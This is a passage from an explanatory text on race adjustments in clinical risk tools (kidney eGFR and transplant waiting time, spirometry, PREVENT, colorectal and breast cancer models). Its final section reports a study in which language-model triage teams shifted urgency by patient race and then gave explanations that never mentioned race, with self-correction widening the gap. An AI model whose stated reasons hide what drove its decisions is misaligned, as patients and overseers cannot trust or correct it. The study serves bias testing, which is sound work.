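Doctors were using group-aware formulas long before hospitals bought AI. Some include a race adjustment, a term that changes the result according to the patient's recorded race. Race has recently been removed from several widely used tools and kept in others, so researchers can study what happened to real patients, unlike in the experiments in the previous section.

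### Why race is disputed when age and sex mostly are not

Age and sex are sensitive attributes too, but few doctors object to formulas that use them. Kidneys filter less blood as people age, and men have more muscle than women on average, which affects some blood tests. Hospitals record both attributes fairly reliably, and their meaning changes little between countries.

The case for using race is weaker on each of these points. *Bias in medical AI* describes race as a social category and an unreliable proxy for genetic differences, and adds that adjusting for race has become acceptable even when nobody understands what race represents in a given context. A difference between Black and White patients may come from poverty, discrimination, worse care or a small sample. The label may also be a guess, as it was for some patients in the hospital lung laboratory described in *Adopting Global Lung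 Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation*, where technicians inferred race if patients had not stated it. That laboratory's "Black" category included immigrants from Africa and the Caribbean as well as people whose families had long lived in the United States.

How researchers can test a race adjustment depends on what the tool does. Doctors use kidney and lung formulas to interpret a current measurement. If a group is less healthy because of how society treats it, an adjustment based on that group's average can make illness look normal. Heart and cancer formulas predict a future event, so researchers can follow patients and see whether the predictions were right.

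### Kidney function and the transplant list

Doctors usually estimate kidney function, expressed as the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), from the level of creatinine in the blood. A higher eGFR means healthier kidneys. Some early studies found higher creatinine in Black participants. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* explains that researchers attributed this to greater muscle mass, but that this was conjecture. Some of the studies included few Black patients, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026).

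The two main equations raised the estimate for Black patients by 16% and 21%. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026) gives the exact factors, 1.159 for the CKD-EPI equation and 1.210 for the MDRD equation. Under CKD-EPI,

eGFR for a Black patient = 1.159 × eGFR for any other patient with the same creatinine, age and sex.

In the United States, patients with advanced kidney disease can start collecting waiting time for a transplant when their eGFR falls to 20. A Black patient with an eGFR of 18 without the race adjustment had an eGFR of 20.9 with it, and did not qualify until the unadjusted figure fell to 17.3. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, studied 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease and found that these patients reached the threshold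 sooner without the race adjustment. They also found that the commonly used estimates were a poor match for directly measured kidney function.

A task force of two American kidney organisations recommended an equation without race, and the 2021 version of CKD-EPI omits it. But *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which leaving out race led to greater underestimates of kidney function in Black patients than in White patients. Underestimates can lead to unnecessary treatment. One way to avoid choosing between these errors is to measure something other than creatinine. Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* points to cystatin C, a blood protein that depends less on muscle mass.

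Replacing the equation does not restore waiting time that patients have already lost. *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes how the national transplant network banned equations with a race term from 27 July 2022. From 5 January 2023, the network also required hospitals to search the records of Black patients on their lists and restore the time that these patients would have had without the race adjustment.

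Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues reported the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. They analysed data from January 2022 to June 2025 on 181,314 candidates on the kidney waiting list, of whom 56,344 were Black. They used an interrupted time series, which compares the level and trend of a rate before and after a policy begins.

| | Black candidates | All other candidates |
|---|---|---|
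| Change in transplants per 1,000 listings when the policy began | +5.3 | No significant change |
| 95% confidence interval | +3.5 to +7.0 | −1.8 to +0.7 |
| Monthly trend afterwards | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The policy credited 21,119 candidates with extra waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years. This is a large gain, since the average wait is three to five years according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. By the end of the study, 7,484 of these candidates had received a kidney. The later decline was the same in both columns, so it probably had a cause other than the policy.

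The lack of a measurable loss for other candidates needs to be interpreted more cautiously, because moving some people up a waiting list moves others down unless more organs become available. Khazanchi told Oza (2026), in *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*, that a growing supply of kidneys may explain the result.

The policy also missed many people. Oza reports that it affected 27% of Black patients. (The 21,119 would be 37% of the Black candidates in the analysis, so the two figures seem to refer to different populations.) Some patients first learn they have kidney disease when their kidneys fail, so they have no earlier test results to correct. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found that, of 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital, 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records and only 109 received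 extra time. Patients with the least access to doctors were therefore the most likely to miss out.

Hospitals could identify the patients who deserved this waiting time only because they had recorded race. If they had deleted race from their records as well as from the equation, they could have corrected future estimates but not the waiting list. The switch to the 2021 equation is also incomplete. McGovern reported in *From Equation to Equity* (October 2026) that American health systems had adopted it unevenly.

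### Lung function

Spirometry measures how much air a person can breathe out and how fast. Doctors compare the result with the value expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Older equations for calculating this expected value also used race, and gave lower values for Black people.

Suppose a Black patient breathes out 3.2 litres. If the race-based equation predicts 3.8 litres, the patient has 84% of the predicted value, which is within the usual normal range of 80% to 120%. If a race-neutral equation predicts 4.1 litres, the same breath is 78% of the predicted value and counts as low.

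In 2022 the Global Lung Function Initiative, an international research group, introduced race-neutral equations that are in effect a weighted average across racial groups. To estimate the effect of the change, researchers applied the old and new equations to data on 369,077 people and used a national survey to project the results onto the US population.

| Classification | Americans who could move to a different category |
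|---|---|
| Whether breathing is impaired | 12.5 million |
| Medical impairment rating | 8.16 million |
| Eligibility for jobs such as firefighting | 2.28 million |
| Severity of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 2.05 million |
| Military disability compensation | 413,000 |

The effects differ by race. One broad type of impairment, in which the lungs hold too little air or the cause is unclear, would increase by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among White people. Annual disability payments would rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by $0.5 billion for White veterans.

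A worse lung test result may bring a person treatment, more frequent check-ups or compensation, but it can also harm them. A Black applicant to a fire service could fail the medical under the new equations after passing it under the old ones, and a surgeon may hesitate to operate on someone whose lungs appear weak. Judging whether Black patients gain overall requires deciding how much each of these consequences matters.

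Predictive accuracy does not settle the choice either. The two sets of equations ranked people about equally well by their risk of symptoms, new disease and death, and their AUCs differed by about 0.01 or less. They differ mainly in the cutoff between normal and abnormal. Lotfinia and colleagues found a similar pattern in chest X-ray models.

Later tests on the same patients provide better evidence. In *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*, Black patients whom only the new equations classified as abnormal had a similar course to those whom both the old and new equations classified as abnormal. White patients whom the new equations reclassified as normal resembled those whom both classified as normal. This suggests that the old equations missed real disease in Black patients, though the study covers a single hospital.

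Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, reports that it has switched to the new equations, as have other health systems. Its researchers also want a remedy for people whose disability payments were too low because of the old equations. As with the transplant list, finding these people would require records of their race.

### Heart disease

From 2013, US guidelines recommended that doctors estimate a patient's risk of heart disease with the pooled cohort equations, which included race as an input, coded as Black, White or other. Their data came from people who joined studies between 1968 and 1990. The American Heart Association published a replacement, PREVENT, in 2023. It uses age, sex and standard risk factors but not race, and its developers derived and tested it on data from about 6 million people. New guidelines adopted it in March 2026.

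In Undark, the physician LaShyra Nolen writes that the science seems to have become more accurate once race was removed. PREVENT may well be more accurate, but comparing it with the older equations cannot show that removing race was the reason, because PREVENT also uses more recent data, many more patients and additional inputs such as kidney function. To isolate the effect of race, researchers would have to fit the same equations to the same data with and without it.

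PREVENT also generally gives lower risk estimates than the old equations. If a guideline kept the old treatment threshold, fewer people would qualify for preventive drugs, and some Black patients who qualified before would no longer do so. The effect on treatment therefore depends on the threshold as well as the inputs.

PREVENT can account for social conditions using the patient's zip code. *Exploring the Complexity of Considering Race in the Practice of Medicine* explains that the calculator uses the zip code to estimate how deprived the area is, for patients of every race. Because zip code is a proxy for race, race may still influence the result indirectly. But deprivation is a plausible cause of heart disease, and Black and White patients from the same zip code receive the same adjustment.

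### Cancer tools without race

Removing race has worked less well in some cancer tools. Khor and colleagues built models to predict whether colorectal cancer would return after surgery, so that doctors could follow high-risk patients more closely. They studied 4,230 patients in southern California. The table compares a model that omits race and ethnicity with one that includes them and lets their effect vary with the stage of the cancer. Both models flag anyone with a predicted risk of at least 5%.

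| Group | Missed recurrences, without → with race | False alarms, without → with race | Net benefit, without → with race |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% → 7.9% | 69.1% → 64.1% | 62.7% → 60.4% |
| Black | 8.3% → 7.0% | 65.0% → 74.9% | 72.5% → 70.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% → 9.2% | 70.0% → 75.7% | 65.2% → 66.2% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% → 1.6% | 64.4% → 81.9% | 65.7% → 67.5% |

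Khor and colleagues found that a model without race missed a larger share of recurrences in every minority group than among White patients. Including race reduced these misses and made the predicted risks for Black patients much better calibrated. The researchers conclude that simply omitting race may lead to worse care for minority patients.

The same table contains evidence against that conclusion. The overall share of missed recurrences barely changed, from 7.2% to 7.3%. Each group's recurrence rate implies that the model with race missed roughly ten fewer recurrences among minority patients and ten more among White patients. That model would fail the test of fairness without harm, because White patients did worse on this measure.

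Net benefit weighs the recurrences found against the unnecessary follow-up, as a percentage of the best possible result. Including race made the model slightly better by this measure for Hispanic and Asian patients but slightly worse for Black patients. Following every Hispanic patient closely had a net benefit of 67.5%, which was higher than using the model with or without race.

Khor and colleagues also trained a separate model for each group. This made missed recurrences more equal across groups but lowered the AUC in every group, probably because each model had less data.

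The case for keeping race is stronger for a breast cancer model that American doctors can use to decide how often to screen a woman and whether she needs extra scans. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction* reports that a version without race and ethnicity predicted only 61 advanced cancers among Black women for every 100 that occurred, while the original predicted the right number. The original placed 75.3% of the Black women who developed advanced cancer in the intermediate or high risk categories, but the version without them placed only 47.5% there.

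For Asian women, by contrast, the tool overestimated risk, predicting 128 cancers for every 100 that occurred. These opposite errors are an example of the averaging described in the section on blindness.

### Race as a correction for poor records

Race can also improve a prediction when another input is less reliable for one group. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) examines one such input, family history of colorectal cancer. Having a close relative with the disease raises a person's risk, but doctors may not ask every patient about it, and some patients do not know their family history.

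Suppose that two groups each have 1,000 people, of whom 100 have a family history. The risk of cancer is 4% for people with a family history and 2% for everyone else. In group A, the records include all 100. In group B, they include only 50, so the 950 people with no recorded history include 50 who do have one. Their average risk is

(50 × 4% + 900 × 2%) / 950 = 2.1%,

compared with 2.0% in group A. "No family history" is therefore less reassuring in group B. A model that receives the group can learn this, but a blind model treats the two entries as equivalent.

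The researchers tested the idea on 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of whom were Black. Black participants were less likely to report a family history (5.9% compared with 8.4%) and more likely to say they did not know. A reported family history raised the odds of cancer within ten years by a factor of 1.74 among White participants but made no measurable difference among Black participants (a factor of 0.98, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.72 to 1.29).

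They then compared a model without race with one that included it and let the effect of family history differ by race. Adding race improved calibration for both groups. It also raised Black people's share of the half of the sample with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. The race adjustment therefore directed more screening towards Black people, the opposite of what the kidney adjustment did for transplants. It barely improved ranking, raising the AUC for Black participants from 0.608 to 0.611.

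Missing family histories can explain only part of this result. In the example above, recording half as many relatives changed the risk by just 0.1 percentage points. The factor would fall from 1.74 to even 1.29 only if nearly half of the Black participants without a recorded family history actually had one, assuming that family history matters equally in both groups and that the unrecorded cases are typical. False reports of family history, differences in earlier screening and chance may also have contributed. The pattern remained when Zink and colleagues checked several other explanations, including income, education and insurance.

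Much of the shift in who counts as high-risk probably came from a separate part of the model. Among people with no reported family history, Black participants had 1.38 times the odds of cancer. Zink and colleagues attribute this to several causes, including unequal access to screening and care.

The data-quality argument is sound in general, but it supports using race only as a temporary correction. A hospital that asked every patient about family history would have less need for it. The correction also has to match the quality of the hospital's own records. A correction estimated from a clinic that rarely asks Black patients about family history may be wrong for a clinic that always asks.

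### How many decisions change

*Patient-centred* arguments for keeping race start from the doctor's decision. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) treats race as a possible predictor of illness. Let x be everything else the doctor knows. The doctor can use P(illness | x) or P(illness | x, race). If both are accurate, adding race cannot make the best decision worse for patients on average, and leaving it out lowers their well-being whenever the two probabilities lead to different decisions. On this view, race can be useful even if it does not cause the illness. Some patients may find its use offensive, but they might still accept it if the health benefit is large enough.

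However, the benefit of including race may be small. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023) found that a model without race underestimated diabetes risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for White patients. Adding race corrected the predictions but changed few decisions in ways that mattered.

To see why, let the cost of a screening test be 1 and the benefit of finding the disease be b. For a patient with risk p, the test is worth

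b · p − 1,

so it is worthwhile if p is above 1/b. If b is 50, the threshold is 2%. A patient whose true risk is 6% gets the test even if the model's estimate is 4.5%, so the error does no harm. A patient whose true risk is 2.4% and whose estimate is 1.8% misses the test, but loses only 50 × 0.024 − 1 = 0.2, a fifth of the cost of a test. Errors change decisions mainly near the threshold, where the costs and benefits of screening almost balance.

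In the diabetes study, including race produced an average gain of 0.015 per person on this scale. For 1,000 people, the total gain is equal in value to 15 screening tests.

Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*. They found that including race may have a larger benefit when a tool rations care. Suppose a programme has one place left and a blind model gives it to a patient whose true risk is 9% instead of one whose true risk is 12%. With b at 50, the loss is 50 × 0.03 = 1.5, many times the loss in the screening example. Coots and colleagues assumed that the models with race gave accurate risks, which tends to favour including race.

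These small averages are compatible with the breast cancer result. Most people in a screening population never develop the disease, so an average over everyone can be small even if a model misses many of the few who do. How much these missed cases matter depends on whether extra screening would have helped those women. A hospital should therefore look at both the average benefit and the cases missed in each group.

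Opponents of race adjustment also object that the argument for including race assumes accurate probabilities, whereas the kidney equations turned a poorly understood difference in creatinine into a rule for every Black patient. They argue that while the cause of such a difference is unknown, medicine should prefer the practice that may reduce health inequities to the one that may worsen them. This is a good argument against the kidney adjustment, which delayed transplants for a group that already had more kidney failure. But the same principle favours keeping race in the breast cancer model, because removing it makes doctors overlook more Black women at high risk.

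### Race in the text that language models read

Anyone can look up what the race term in an equation does. A language model that reads a patient's notes has no such term, and its developers may never have decided how the word "Black" should affect its output.

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, report the full results of the triage experiment mentioned in the section on blindness. They used 120 real emergency cases, in versions that differed only in the patient's stated race. Teams of five copies of the same model first answered independently, then discussed the case for two rounds, and a final step combined their answers. They tested five models with four patterns of communication, for a total of 20 set-ups.

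Before any discussion, changing "White" to "Black" altered the triage level in 6.2% to 10.6% of comparisons, depending on the model. Most of these changes made the Black version more urgent. For the Llama model, 99 made it more urgent and 11 made it less urgent. After discussion, the Black version was more urgent on average in all 20 set-ups. The earlier result of 57 out of 60 runs is also based on averages over the full set of cases.

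The differences were small, ranging from 0.02 to 0.07 of a level on a five-level scale. The average was about 0.04, equivalent to moving four patients in 100 up by one level. The models were about equally accurate for both versions on 60 cases checked against the hospital's recorded triage levels. Four of the five models had slightly lower error for the Black version, because the models tended to rate patients as less urgent than the hospital had.

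Wang and colleagues object that giving Black patients more urgent care, though it may sound like a benefit, makes care depend on identity rather than need. It can also expose patients to unnecessary tests and take staff away from others. The results show an effect of race that nobody had specified or justified, though they do not show that anyone was harmed.

The effect was hard to remove late in the process. Adding a fairness instruction to the final step, or deleting every mention of race from the text it received, changed the gap by no more than about 0.02, because race had already affected the first models' triage levels. Asking each model to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 set-ups. In a further test, the models explained their decisions, and none of the 1,983 explanations behind differing decisions mentioned race.

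Withholding race from every model at the start closed the gap and left accuracy about the same. Wang and colleagues prefer a different fix, in which each model on the team is given a different race for the patient. When all the models had access to each other's answers, this reduced the remaining disagreement between those given a Black patient and those given a White one by 67% to 94%. But it keeps race in the discussion without a medical reason, so withholding race seems preferable unless race has a defined purpose. Neither fix has been shown to work when other details in the notes reveal the patient's race.

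A hospital can also use the study's method to test a system without knowing any real patient's race, by running it on versions of the same case that differ only in the patient's race and comparing the final decisions. But a system that never receives race will always pass, even if it serves one group badly. The cost-prediction algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined would have passed.

### When to keep race, and why to keep recording it

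By November 2026, a growing number of medical specialties and institutions had moved away from tools that use race, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). But the change is far from complete. The California Health Care Foundation describes a "long tail" of lesser-known tools in hospital software, laboratory ranges and departmental rules. Nobody keeps a full list, and responsibility is divided among doctors, software suppliers, specialty societies and insurers. Section 1557 requires American hospitals to identify tools that use race, which should reveal some of them.

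Critics of race adjustment have proposed deciding which tools should keep it by asking whether there is strong evidence for the adjustment, whether the difference between groups has a plausible cause, and whether the adjustment would reduce or increase health inequities. The old kidney equations do badly on all three questions. The breast cancer model does well on the first and third, but on the second, race may stand for causes that nobody has measured.

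One question these results raise is whether a more direct measurement, such as cystatin C, local deprivation or a properly recorded family history, could replace race. Another is whether race improves actual decisions for each group that has to report it. Comparing models with and without group attributes, as Suriyakumar and colleagues do, could show whether it does.

There are also published tools for such reviews. *Critical Appraisal for Racial and Ethnic Equity in Clinical Prediction Models Extension* presents one for judging whether a prediction model may contribute to racial inequity. Runquist gives health systems criteria for retaining race or ancestry as a variable. AJMC (2024) reports that Coots and colleagues doubt any single rule will suit every model, and want the people responsible for each model to discuss the role of race openly.

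A hospital needs race in its records whether or not its risk tools use race as an input. Khor and colleagues could find the missed recurrences in a model without race only because they knew which patients were Hispanic or Asian. A hospital that uses PREVENT or the 2021 kidney equation needs the same information to check whether the tool works equally well across racial and ethnic groups in its own patient population.

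Race and ethnicity data may become harder to obtain in the United States. Healthcare Innovation's *Addressing Racial and Ethnic Health Disparities* reports that the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, warned that declining federal support for collecting these data could make disparities harder to measure. The kidney researcher Deidra Crews told Talking Points Memo, in *The Trump Admin’s War on Data Is Compromising Major Health Advancements*, that without federal race data, nobody could track whether more Black and Hispanic patients were receiving dialysis at home, a treatment that doctors offer them less often.
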